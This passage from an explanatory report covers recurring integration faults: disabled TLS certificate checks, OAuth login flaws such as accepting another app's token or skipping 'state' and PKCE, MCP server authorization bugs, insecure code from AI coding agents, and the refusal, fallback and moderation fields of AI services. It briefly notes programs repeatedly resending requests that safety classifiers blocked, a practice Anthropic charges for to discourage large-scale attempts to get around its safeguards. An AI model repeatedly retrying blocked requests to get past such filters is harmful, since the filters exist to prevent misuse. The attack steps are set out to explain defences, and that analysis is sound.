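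His best argument is about what the change did not fix. cURL has checked certificates by default since October 2002. For *disabling cert checks* (2025), he searched the code-hosting site GitHub for programs that turn the check off. About 140,000 repositories appeared to set VERIFYPEER to "false", and a search for 0 gave another 153,000 matches. Some of these are harmless, because a program may disable the check only under certain conditions or verify the certificate another way. But nobody who writes "false" there has mistaken a number for a truth value. A better interface can prevent PayPal's kind of error but does little about developers who want the check gone. Georgiev and colleagues had also found that almost all the payment modules in the shopping carts they examined disabled the check outright.

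### Android apps since 2012

Android checks certificates correctly by default, but lets an app replace the check with its own code. The replacement signals a bad certificate by raising an error, so a method that does nothing accepts every certificate. In Chase's app, the replacement returned before it reached the line that called the real check, probably because someone had left a temporary change in place. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025) lists 30 basic ways developers write this method and 22 ways they combine them. Some versions only write the certificate to a log, and others accept any certificate that hasn't expired. *Okara* (2026), a study that used language models to find such code, describes a related fault in the separate method for checking host names. The code examines the name the app asked for but never looks at the names in the certificate, so it can approve a connection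 regardless of which server answered.

Fahl and colleagues made the first large count in 2012. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) reports that Fahl's team analysed 13,500 popular free Android apps and found 8% open to attack because of insecure certificate code. Among apps with custom checking code, 95% had code that turned the check off. A year later, the team found similar problems in 14% of 1,009 iOS apps.

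Google responded by changing Android's defaults and giving developers a safer way to make exceptions. Android 7, in August 2016, introduced a settings file so that developers would not have to write checking code. It also stopped trusting certificate authorities that the phone's user had added, unless an app opted in. Android 9, in August 2018, blocked unencrypted connections by default. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store, Google Play, would reject apps with unsafe checking code, and during 2019 it began requiring new apps and updates to target Android 9.

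Oltrogge and colleagues examined 1,335,322 free apps and found that only 99,212 had their own settings file. Of those files, 88.87% made the app less secure than the default, mostly by allowing unencrypted connections again. Developers who are happy with the defaults have little reason to write a settings file, so that percentage overstates how often developers weaken security. The remaining 93% of apps left the defaults alone, and those that targeted a recent enough version of Android were protected by them. Some of the weakening was plainly careless, though. In 1,609 apps, the file contained a sample from an advertising library's documentation that allows unencrypted connections everywhere except to the placeholder address example.com. Another 1,310 apps gave a full web address where the file needs a bare host name, and Android ignores such an entry without showing an error message.

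The settings file also did not stop apps from using code to replace the check. In a random sample of 15,000 apps, 5,511 contained vulnerable checking code. When the researchers submitted 18 test apps with known faults to Google Play, the store's filter let 16 through, including one whose checking method was empty and always in use.

They also cite two counts from the years between, by Sounthiraraj and colleagues (2014) and Rahaman and colleagues (2019). With the figure from *Okara*, the record for Android is as follows:

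| Study | Apps analysed | Share with vulnerable code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fahl and colleagues, 2012 | 13,500 | 8% |
| Sounthiraraj and colleagues, 2014 | 23,418 | 6% suspected, 3% confirmed |
| Rahaman and colleagues, 2019 | 6,181 | 25% |
| Oltrogge and colleagues, 2020 | 15,000 | 37% |
| *Okara*, 2026 | 37,349 | 22% |

The studies used different tools on different samples, so their numbers can't establish a rise and fall. The tool behind the 37% can't tell whether an app ever runs the flawed code, and Sounthiraraj's team could confirm the problem in only half of the apps they suspected. Still, the problem seems to have persisted despite a decade of publicity, better defaults and store checks.

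Some of the vulnerable code comes from people other than the app developer. In *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation*, Pourali, Yu and colleagues (2024) traced faulty checks in popular Android apps to the party responsible and found a widespread practice they call validation hijacking. Code in one part of an app, which may be a third-party library, replaces the default check for the whole app with a faulty one or with none. A developer who sensibly left Android's default check alone can therefore lose it by adding a third-party library.

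## How did OAuth logins turn "this token is valid" into "this is the user"?

A genuine certificate for the wrong domain passes every check except the one that compares names. Logins through Facebook, Google and Microsoft accounts had a similar gap. A site could receive a correct answer about a user's credential, read it correctly and still let in the wrong person, because the user had given it to someone else.

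### What a token records

OAuth is a protocol that lets an app use a person's data on another service without getting their password. Suppose Alice wants a printing app to fetch her photos from Facebook. The app sends her to Facebook, which checks her password and asks whether she agrees. If she does, the app receives an *access token*, a string of characters that it attaches to its requests for her photos. Facebook's records link the string to Alice, the app and the permissions she granted.

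The token can reach the app in two ways. In the *implicit grant*, Facebook sends it through Alice's browser or phone. In the *authorization code grant*, Facebook sends only a temporary code through the browser. The app's server then exchanges the code for a token, using a secret that identifies the app.

All this is authorization, meaning permission to use data. A login needs authentication, which establishes who is logging in. *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers* (Chen, Pei and colleagues, 2014) points out that neither version of OAuth specified how to authenticate users. The large providers offered OAuth for logins anyway. An app could use its token to request the account's ID, then log the user in as the person with that ID.

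In OAuth 1.0, an app had to sign each request with its secret, so a token was useless to any other app. OAuth 2.0, published in October 2012, dropped the signatures to simplify developers' work. Its usual tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them.

### Another app's token

Providers give developers ready-made code for logins, called a software development kit (SDK). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Explicating SDKs*, noticed a dangerous way of using Microsoft's. The guide showed an app on the user's device obtaining a token and using it to request the user's name and ID. This is safe if the whole app runs on the device. Many apps also have a server, though, and a developer could reasonably pass the token to the server and make the same request from there:

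```
user = provider.get_user(token)
if user exists:
    log in as user.id
```

The attack takes four steps:

1. Alice installs a game and lets it read her public profile.
2. The game receives a genuine token for her account.
3. The game's author, who is dishonest, sends this token to the server of a different app that Alice uses.
4. That server uses the token to request the user's details, receives Alice's, and opens her account.

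The provider's reply in step 4 is correct, because the token is valid and belongs to Alice. But she gave the token to the game, and the reply contains only her details.

PayPal's developers had given cURL a wrong value, but OAuth login code can handle every value correctly and still be unsafe because it doesn't know which app received the token. The token is an opaque string, so the server can't get this information from it. Ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem, because real users get in and invented tokens fail. To find it, a developer would have to try a genuine token from a second app.

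Wang and colleagues tried this attack on 27 well-rated apps from the Windows 8 store, and it worked on 21 of them. Chen and colleagues examined 616 popular mobile apps, mostly on Android. Of the 149 that used OAuth, 89 had a security fault. Among 72 apps with Facebook logins, 61 relied on the plain implicit grant and were open to this attack, including Instagram and Avast's antivirus app. The developers of another, Friendcaster, were confused by the report because they thought Facebook tied each token to one app and checked this on every call, as OAuth 1.0 did.

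As a defence, Facebook let an app's server send a proof computed from the token and the app's secret, and rejected the request if the token belonged to another app. Eleven of the 72 apps used this defence, and ten used it correctly. The exception was Keek, a video app with more than 60 million users. Keek's phone app sent the proof to Facebook and reported to Keek's server that Facebook had accepted it. The server then made an ordinary request without any proof. An attacker controls their own phone, so they could send the "accepted" message without contacting Facebook.

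OAuth 1.0 signed every request, but that did not fully solve the problem. Pinterest and Quora used Twitter's OAuth 1.0 logins and shipped their secrets inside their phone apps, and Chen and colleagues found those secrets by simple reverse engineering.

### A login that someone else started

The second common fault involves a value called `state`. A provider's response returns to the site through the user's browser, and any web page can make a browser load an address. An attacker starts logging in to a site with their own Facebook account, intercepts the response, and puts its address, including the code, into a web page. When Alice opens the page, her browser sends the code to the site, which logs her in to the attacker's account. If she then adds a credit card, the attacker gets access to it. On sites that let users link a Facebook identity to an existing account, the attacker may be able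 to link their Facebook identity to Alice's account and log in as her.

To prevent this, the site generates a random `state` value, ties it to the browser's session and sends it with the login request. The provider returns the value unchanged, and the site compares it with the one in the session. In the attack they don't match, because Alice's browser never started this login. Without the comparison, the site can verify that the code is genuine but not that the same browser began and finished the login. OAuth 2.0 made `state` optional, and legitimate logins work without it.

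Formal analyses had found the OAuth protocol secure as long as everyone followed its security guidelines. *The Devil is in the (Implementation) Details* (Sun and Beznosov, 2012) examined the login systems of Facebook, Microsoft and Google, and 96 popular English-language sites that accepted Facebook logins. Sun and Beznosov studied the web traffic of 15 sites by hand, then built tools to try each attack on all 96. About a third of the sites allowed the account swap just described.

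They also found that 64% of the sites let an attacker impersonate a user by sending a stolen or guessed login credential. This figure combines several faults, including Facebook's failure to limit codes to a single use, so it doesn't show how many sites would have accepted another app's token. On 9% of the sites, the credential was the user's Facebook profile, and anyone who knew the public account number could log in as that user. Twelve sites used Gigya, a service that wraps many login systems in one interface. Gigya signed the profiles it passed on, but about half of the twelve sites never verified the signature.

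During the study, Facebook changed its SDK to stop storing access tokens in browser cookies, where an eavesdropper could read them. The change broke logins on sites that relied on the cookie. When Sun and Beznosov repeated their tests, many sites were saving the token in a cookie themselves or putting it in a web address.

### Assumptions that the documentation left out

Wang and colleagues examined whether developers who followed an SDK's documentation would end up with secure apps. They spent six months on three SDKs: Facebook's for PHP, Microsoft's Live Connect, and the Windows 8 authentication broker. For each, they built a formal model of the SDK and the systems beneath it, and let the app call the SDK in any way the documentation allowed. A verification tool then searched for a sequence of calls that would give an attacker another user's account or mix up two people's credentials. If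 the tool found one, either the model was wrong or the SDK's security depended on something the developer had to do. In the second case, the researchers recorded that assumption, added it to the model, and searched again.

Facebook's instructions contained three code samples. The first got the user's ID, the second made a request on the user's behalf, and the third produced a login or logout link. A page that only got the ID could attach an attacker's ID to a session that still held another user's token. A page that produced the link without making a request could leak a token from which an attacker could derive the app's secret. The instructions didn't mention either danger, but Facebook changed the SDK in both cases so that developers no longer had to know about them.

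Microsoft's sample code had an empty function for developers to fill in, with a comment telling them to save a token with "the user id on the site". Wang and colleagues took this to mean the Microsoft account ID and built a working attack on the resulting code. Microsoft replied that it had meant the site's own ID, such as a student number, and its only fix was to clarify the comment.

The researchers also tested live sites for two of the faults they found. Six of seven sites on the hosting platform Heroku could attach Alice's ID to an attacker's session, and 14 of 21 sites allowed the account swap that `state` prevents. These samples are too small to give reliable rates. The models are stronger evidence because they show that a developer can follow all the documented instructions and still build an insecure app.

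### What stricter rules changed

Wang and colleagues reported the attack that uses another app's token to the OAuth working group in June 2012, and the final standard included a section warning about it. The warning didn't solve the problem. Two years later, Chen and colleagues found the fault in 61 of 72 apps, though their sample differs too much from the earlier one to show a trend.

OpenID Connect, a login standard that extends OAuth, supplies the missing context. The provider also issues an *ID token*, a signed statement of who the user is and which app it is for. An app must reject an ID token meant for another app. The ID token also contains a `nonce`, a random value that the app created for this login, and can include a hash of the access token. An attacker who substitutes a stolen access token can't produce an ID token to match. According to *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*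 (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), also known as RFC 9700, an app using plain OAuth can't detect the substitution. But the app still has to check the ID token before it uses anything else, and Gigya's customers show that developers don't always check signed data.

RFC 9700 also advises against the implicit grant. It recommends that each access token specify its *audience*, the service that may accept it, and requires that service to check the audience on every request. The audience differs from the app that received the token, but ignoring either lets a genuine token be accepted where it should be rejected.

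RFC 9700 relies partly on a check by the provider to address the same problem as `state`. In *PKCE* (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the app creates a secret for each login, sends a hash of it at the start, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code. The provider refuses the exchange if the secret doesn't match the hash. If an attacker plants their own code in Alice's browser, the secret from her login won't match the hash from theirs.

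The attacker can get around this if the provider also accepts logins without a hash. They remove the hash from their own login, so when the code the provider issued comes back with a secret, the provider has nothing to compare the secret with and ignores it. Java likewise skipped a check when its `algorithm` field was empty. Correct use of `state` would stop the attack, but "many OAuth clients do not use or check state properly". RFC 9700 therefore requires providers to reject a secret if no hash came first, because an app's developer can't accidentally skip a check that the provider enforces.

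These rules are still growing. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, December 2025) is a draft that covers threats discovered since the earlier documents.

### Servers for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools such as databases and file stores. An MCP server often accepts one token from the agent's software, the MCP client, and uses another to reach a service such as GitHub on the user's behalf.

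The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) didn't require authentication. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth and required clients to use PKCE, and the June version required servers to check each token's audience. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from forwarding a client's token to another service. It recommends but doesn't require that clients verify the `state` value, while MCP's *Security Best Practices* (2025) makes `state` compulsory for servers that act as go-betweens in a login.

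The old fault has already reappeared in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes how a client would name the server it wanted a token for, but FastMCP's login component ignored the name and issued the token for a general base address. As vuln.today's *CVE-2025-69196* explains, a server then could not verify that a token was meant for it. Even a correctly written audience check would have had nothing useful to compare. Version 2.14.2 fixed the flaw.

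GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes a second FastMCP flaw, in how it checked consent. GitHub skips its consent page if the user has already approved an app. FastMCP connected many clients to GitHub as a single app, and didn't properly check that the user had approved the client requesting access. A client that the user had never approved could therefore get in on the user's earlier approval.

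Audience checks can also fail by blocking requests. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) cites a project in which a mismatch during token validation stopped the server from handling requests. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) calls confusion over audiences the most common exploit in production, but gives no count.

The largest measurement so far is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found 7,973 live servers, of which 41% offered their tools without any authentication and 2,428 used OAuth. They could fully test only 119, all of which let new clients register automatically. All 119 had at least one flaw. In 114, an attacker could register a client with their own return address and receive the login code of any user they tricked into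 approving it.

PKCE gives the clearest test of a stricter rule. More than a year after MCP required clients to use it, 81 of the 119 servers still accepted logins without the hash, or with a weaker variant that exposes the secret. An earlier test of OAuth providers, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found such downgrades possible at 43% of those that supported PKCE. The two tests covered different populations, so they don't show that enforcement got worse, but requiring clients to use PKCE clearly didn't make servers enforce it.

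Only three servers had a missing or predictable `state`. This suggests progress since 2012, but Zhou and colleagues tested with a single client program and checked only whether the value was present and hard to guess, not whether anything compared it afterwards. They also didn't measure whether servers check a token's audience, so the study can't show how many would accept a token meant for another server.

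## Why do competent developers keep making these mistakes?

Capable programmers wrote the faulty code at PayPal, at Instagram and in OpenSSL, so lack of skill is a poor explanation. Researchers have suggested instead that the interface may be confusing or the documentation thin. Developers may also copy an unsafe example, or test only the case where everything goes well. And they often first encounter a security check as an error message that keeps their program from working.

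Most of these explanations could account for PayPal's two lines of cURL settings, so it is hard to tell from finished software which ones apply. Experiments are better for distinguishing them, although the main ones are about cryptography and Android security, not AI services.

### Where developers look for help

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with 54 Android programmers, most of them students. It was first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. Each programmer had four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could consult only Android's official documentation, another only Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a third only two books. The fourth group could use anything. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

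| Permitted source | Working solutions | Of these, secure | Of these, insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The groups were almost the same size, and the first two produced the same number of secure solutions. The rest of the people restricted to the official documentation mostly got stuck, while people using Stack Overflow also wrote 17 programs that ran but were unsafe. That is arguably worse than getting stuck, because a developer notices when a program doesn't run.

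One task recreated the certificate problem by having the app connect to a server whose certificate carried a slightly different name, which caused an error. Participants with access to Stack Overflow often searched for an error message and pasted in whatever code made it go away. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the code anyway. A clearer interface would not have helped that person. Of the 41 relevant threads that participants opened, 20 contained working code, and ten of those contained only insecure code. Only three of the ten mentioned the risk.

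Participants seldom thought about security. In 79% of the tasks, they never mentioned it while thinking aloud, and only four people typed "secure" or "security" into a search. The 14 professionals completed more tasks than the others, but about two-thirds of the working solutions were secure in both groups. Developers who are better at getting code to work don't seem to write more secure code, though 14 professionals are too few to rule out a modest difference.

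### What a simpler library can do

The same team, with one more author, then varied the interface in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017). Each of 256 Python developers recruited through GitHub used one of five cryptography libraries. With PyCrypto and M2Crypto, developers choose the algorithms and settings. The other three, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, are designed to be easy to use and come with many of those choices already made.

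On tasks that used a single shared key, the odds that a working solution was secure were 11 to 25 times higher with the three simple libraries than with PyCrypto. But the odds of producing a working solution with Keyczar, which had the best security results, were only a tenth of those with PyCrypto. Keyczar's documentation was short and had few examples. One participant commented in giant letters, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Only 23 Keyczar solutions worked, and 18 of those were secure. Participants also gave up on Keyczar more often than on PyCrypto, so those who finished may have been unusually persistent, which would inflate its security figures.

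The library cryptography.io allows a cleaner comparison because it has a simple layer for common jobs and a low-level layer for everything else. Developers did well on tasks that the simple layer covered and poorly on tasks that mostly needed the low-level layer. Both layers share one set of documentation, which suggests that the interface caused the gap, although the tasks also differed.

Certificate checking was the hardest task. Only 22% of the developers who had to do it produced a working solution, and none of those solutions was secure.

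The experiment also shows that ordinary tests can miss insecure code. The researchers supplied test code, and every working solution passed it, because a message encrypted with a weak cipher still decrypts correctly. Yet 78 of the 396 working solutions, about 20%, were insecure although their developers believed them secure. Experience with Python or the library made no noticeable difference to security. A background in security may have helped, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell.

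### How copied code spreads

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) used a classifier to label the site's security-related snippets secure or insecure, then searched for them in 1.3 million Android apps. They reported that 15.4% of the apps contained such snippets, and that 97.9% of those, nearly 200,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet. An app counts even if it has only one, which may have arrived inside a third-party library, like the code that hijacks certificate validation. The figure is therefore a better measure of how far the code has spread than of how many developers pasted it in.

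Search engines add to the problem. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure cryptographic examples from Stack Overflow reach Google's top results and attract more clicks than secure ones. Copying therefore explains how one person's mistake ends up in thousands of products, but not why that person made it. It also means that the number of faulty programs is a poor measure of how many people misunderstood the interface.

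### Warnings for developers

If developers respond mainly to error messages, a library's own messages could steer them. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) modified PyCrypto to print a warning when code ran with a weak algorithm or setting. The warning included the line at fault, the risk, replacement code and instructions for turning the warning off. Fifty-three developers, most of them professionals, worked on two encryption tasks with either the original or the modified library.

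The warning appeared in 11 tasks, and developers then secured the code in eight of them, which gives the paper's headline figure of 73%. With the original library, 22 tasks would have triggered the warning, and only one ended up secure. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but the 73% is imprecise because it rests on only 11 cases. Of the three developers who didn't fix their code, one tried to suppress the warning and two ignored it. The warning appeared in only half of the insecure cases in its group. Everyone was also seeing it for the first time, so the experiment can't show whether developers would still read it after seeing it repeatedly.

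This remedy suits some of the faults described earlier better than others. PyCrypto can warn about a weak cipher because the developer has to name the cipher when calling the library. cURL could likewise have warned about the value "true" that PayPal's code passed to it. But a safety service has no access to the comparison that the developer's code makes after receiving the verdict, so it can't warn about a mistake there.

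### Should developers simply take more care?

Some people hold developers responsible. In a post on its own blog, Stack Overflow (2019) defends copying as efficient and blames developers who use an example without trying to understand its implications. Stenberg made a similar complaint about people who use cURL without reading its documentation. They have a point, because someone who pastes in code they have just called a very bad idea has made a choice, and so have many of the developers behind the hundreds of thousands of matches on GitHub for disabled certificate checks.

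Carelessness doesn't explain the other mistakes well, though. The developers in the Python experiment had been told that their app's users might work in dangerous places and have their devices seized and hacked, yet a fifth of their working solutions were insecure without their knowing it. Ignorance of the subject isn't the usual obstacle either. The Java developers studied in *Jumping Through Hoops* (2016) felt confident about which cryptographic concept they needed but had trouble using the algorithms correctly.

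Wurster and Van Oorschot, as summarised by Acar and colleagues, assume that developers will not put security first unless someone forces or rewards them. Their proposals include compulsory security tools, rewards for secure code, and secure interfaces that are more attractive than the insecure ones. Interface design is therefore part of their solution even though they expect little of developers' motives. Acar and colleagues also cite a comparison of two web applications built to the same specification. Protections that the framework applied automatically improved security, while developers readily forgot those they had to switch on themselves.

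A better interface does little to stop developers who want to remove a check, though, as cURL's history showed. Their employer's rules and reviews matter more.

### When an AI agent writes the integration code

Developers now hand much of this work to AI coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted them by February 2026.

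An agent can read a service's entire documentation before writing any code, which should weaken two of the explanations above. The others may also apply to agents. Language models learn from public code, including the unsafe examples, and a developer may accept an agent's work simply because it runs. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and found that it was frequently insecure and that users rarely asked about security. However, the models in those conversations are long out of date.

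*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) is a better guide to recent performance. It tested two models on Java security interfaces, and each wrote 1,080 programs from prompts that described only the task. Of the 1,019 valid programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 36.6% contained at least one detectable misuse. For Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, the figure was 58.5%. Every valid program that Llama wrote to check certificates or host names contained a misuse, 14 years after Georgiev and colleagues described the problem. Newer models may do better than either. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that generated code repeats mistakes that human programmers are known to make and adds a new one, calling functions that don't exist. The new mistake is less worrying because a Rust program that contains it normally won't compile.

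These rates describe code as the model generates it. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) points out that a developer then accepts, edits or rejects the code, and that most studies leave this step out. Review could remove many of the faults, but doesn't remove them all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that, of the problems that agents introduced and automatic code analysis detected, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. It also cites evidence that people modify agents' code less often than human code.

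Testing is a weak point as well. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of changes that five coding agents submitted to software projects. When the agents changed code that tests should cover, they added or updated tests only about half the time. Coverage was worst for error-handling code, where the tests missed as much as 86% of the code in Java and 81% in Python. This is the most direct measurement here of testing that follows the success path, and error-handling code determines what a program does when a policy service times out. The study has no matching figure for human developers, so it can't show that agents test less thoroughly than people do.

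### Code that calls language models

All of these studies concern security interfaces or code in general. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) come closer to safety verdicts by examining code that calls a language model. A *code smell* is a pattern that tends to cause trouble but isn't necessarily a bug. They compiled nine code smells from research papers, official documentation and public projects, and grouped them into three categories: how the code builds its request, what it assumes about the data going in and out, and which settings it leaves to the provider's defaults.

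Their tool reads Python files one at a time, without running them, and applies a rule for each smell. It found at least one smell in 73.6% of 692 open-source projects, though in only 4.3% of the files, because projects tend to keep their calls to models in a few places. Three smells bear on verdicts:

| Smell | What is missing | Share of projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Model Version Pinning | A fixed model version, so the model and its safety filters can change unannounced | 55.1% |
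| No Structured Output | A required format for a reply that the program will read as data | 43.6% |
| Unbounded Max Metrics | Limits on reply length, waiting time or retries | 42.1% |

None of the nine smells covers ignored refusals, so a project could be free of all nine and still treat every refusal as an empty answer. The advice on structured output tells developers to validate results so that they can handle refusals and other errors. But a required format, a parser or some local validation satisfies the rule, so a program that requests a format and never checks for a refusal passes. Similarly, a program that sets a time limit satisfies the rule on limits, whatever it does when the time runs out.

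The percentages are also approximate. On a hand-labelled sample, 87% of the tool's structured-output alerts were correct, and it found 76% of the real cases. For missing limits, the figures were 78% and 56%. Most errors arose because the setting reached the call indirectly, for example through a variable or a wrapper, and much integration code is in wrappers. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues define their smells as faults in human-written code, but they selected projects by popularity and recent activity, not by who wrote them, so agents may well have written some of the code.

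None of the studies described here measures how often integration code, written by a person or an agent, mishandles a safety verdict. GPT-5.5's 36.6% is a misuse rate for Java security interfaces, and the 43.6% is the share of projects with a missing output format. Neither is an estimate of the share of programs that would send the customer's file.

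## What do AI services report, and what do wrappers and applications keep of it?

The companies that issue safety verdicts publish the verdict formats, and some wrapper makers document how they translate the verdicts. Readers can use these documents to trace a verdict from the service to the application and see where parts of it are lost.

### A refusal that arrives as a success

Web services report how a request went with a status code. A code of 200 means success, one in the 400s means that something was wrong with the request, and one in the 500s means that the server failed. When a safety classifier on one of Anthropic's current models declines a request, the code is 200. Anthropic gives this example, cut down here to the fields that matter:

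```
status:        200
content:       []
stop_reason:   "refusal"
stop_details:
  category:    "cyber"
  explanation: "This request was declined because
                it could enable cyber harm."
```

`content` is empty in this refusal, whereas an ordinary finished answer has text there and the stop reason "end_turn". The category can be "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (asking the model to write out its internal reasoning) or "general_harms". It is null if the refusal fits none of these. The explanation is meant for people to read and its wording may change, so code shouldn't search it for keywords.

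How a program should respond to a refusal depends on the category. A "reasoning_extraction" refusal usually comes from the developer's own prompt, such as one that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before answering. Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt and recommends no other model for these requests. A "frontier_llm" refusal enforces Anthropic's commercial terms. An application that tells every refused user "your request was unsafe" would be wrong in both cases and often unfair in the others, since legitimate security or biology work can also trigger the classifiers.

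Now take a program that handles failures in the usual way:

```
try:
    reply = call_model(request)
except http_error:
    report_failure()
show(reply.text)
```

A refusal raises no HTTP error, so the program shows the user an empty message. The developer is unlikely to notice, because a monitoring system that counts error codes records a success. When requests are sent in bulk, each refused item also comes back with the result type "succeeded", and only the stop reason inside it shows that it was refused.

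Reading the text without checking the stop reason can fail in other ways. An older Anthropic page, from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described responses with a stop reason as containing valid content. The page also showed how to check for refusals, but one of its sample functions, which collects a long answer in pieces, reads the first block of text before it checks the stop reason, and crashes if the list of blocks is empty. A refusal can also arrive midway through an answer, after the model has produced some text. Anthropic tells developers to discard that text, but code that reads only the text would keep it without crashing, so a program that summarises contracts might store half a summary as if it were complete.

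Blind retries don't help much either. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), explains that the refused content is still in the conversation, so sending it to the same model again triggers the same block. When they wrote the guide in June, a refusal before any output cost nothing. Anthropic now charges for such refusals, including those from retries, in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

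Real programs seem to retry like this. In the OpenAI forum thread *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a developer posted a log from May 2025 that shows a program on "attempt 5" of sending a question in Polish about credit risk. The error came from the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, though the question looks harmless. The log doesn't show why the first four attempts failed, but the program evidently wasn't written to stop when a filter blocks a request.

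The format has also changed within a few months. Bricken and colleagues listed three categories, and there are now five. They warned that the whole `stop_details` object could be null. Anthropic's current documentation describes the object as always present on a refusal, though its category and explanation may be null. Under either version, a program that detects refusals by checking for a category would miss some. Both documents tell developers to check the stop reason, and code that does so still works after the changes.

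### When another model answers

A developer can set up a fallback for refused requests. The simplest way is to add one setting to the request. If the first model's classifier declines, Anthropic's server picks another model based on the refusal category and runs the same request on it. The developer can instead name up to three models to try in order. Either way, the program receives one response, which usually contains a normal answer.

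This solves the empty-message problem, but a program reading the response can miss that one model declined and a different one, perhaps less capable, wrote the answer. A company that tested its product with Claude Fable 5 may want to know how often its customers are getting Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If its usage statistics record the model it requested, they will be wrong for all of these answers.

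The response marks the handover with a special block in `content`, which names both models and gives the category of the refusal. Checking for this block seems the obvious way to detect a fallback, and on the first turn it works. On later turns it may not. To avoid running a model that will predictably decline again, the server remembers for about an hour which model took over, and sends the rest of the conversation straight there. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. No model declines on those turns, so there is no handover to mark:

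| Field | Turn on which the fallback happens | Later turn sent straight to the second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `stop_reason` | "end_turn" | "end_turn" |
| `content` | Handover block, then text | Text only |
| `model` | claude-opus-4-8 | claude-opus-4-8 |
| `usage.iterations` | One entry for each model | One entry, of type "fallback_message" |

A program that counts handover blocks would record only one fallback in a conversation where the second model wrote twenty replies. A more reliable sign is the "fallback_message" entry in `usage.iterations`, a list mainly used for billing. The code also has to check that the stop reason isn't "refusal", because the last attempt has the same type of entry when every model in the chain declines.

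Streaming, in which the service sends the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, can also cause a program to credit the wrong model. The first message of the stream names a model. If that model declines halfway through, the second model continues on the same stream, and a program that recorded the name at the start will credit the whole answer to the first.

Fallback also applies only to requests that enable it. According to Bricken and colleagues, the code for retry buttons, regenerated messages and secondary agents often builds its own requests, which can omit the setting. Anthropic advises logging one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge.

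### Probability, severity and confidence

A refusal is a decision that the service has already made. Moderation services and content filters also return grades, which leave more of the decision to the caller. The three largest providers of these grades measure different things:

| Service | What the grade measures | Scale | Harm categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Confidence that the content belongs in a category | 0 to 1 | 13 |
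| Gemini's filters on Google Cloud | Probability of harm and severity of harm, separately | 0 to 1 each, also sorted into four levels | 4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity of the consequences of showing the content | 0 to 7, or only 0, 2, 4 and 6 | 4 |

Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up" to show how probability differs from severity. A filter may give the first sentence a higher probability of being violent, even though a reader may find the second more severe. Gemini's developer interface blocks content based only on probability.

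On Google Cloud the choice is more complicated. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two methods. One uses only the probability, and the other, the default for programs, blocks if either the probability or the severity reaches the threshold. Google's example of a blocked response includes these ratings:

| Category | Probability | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous content | 0.95 (high) | 0.43 (medium) |
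| Hate speech | 0.11 (negligible) | 0.28 (low) |

Suppose a developer sets the threshold for hate speech to "low and above". The probability method would let this response through, but the default method would block it because its severity is low. Google's web console offers only the probability method. A developer could therefore choose a threshold by testing prompts in the console, copy it into a program, and get stricter blocking than in the tests.

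Azure's shorter scale merges neighbouring levels, so that 2 and 3 both become 2, and 4 and 5 both become 4. In Microsoft's published definitions, the example of level 2 for self-harm is a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes. The example of level 3 is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and is asking for advice. An application might reasonably ignore the first and show the second writer a helpline number, but the shorter scale gives both a score of 2.

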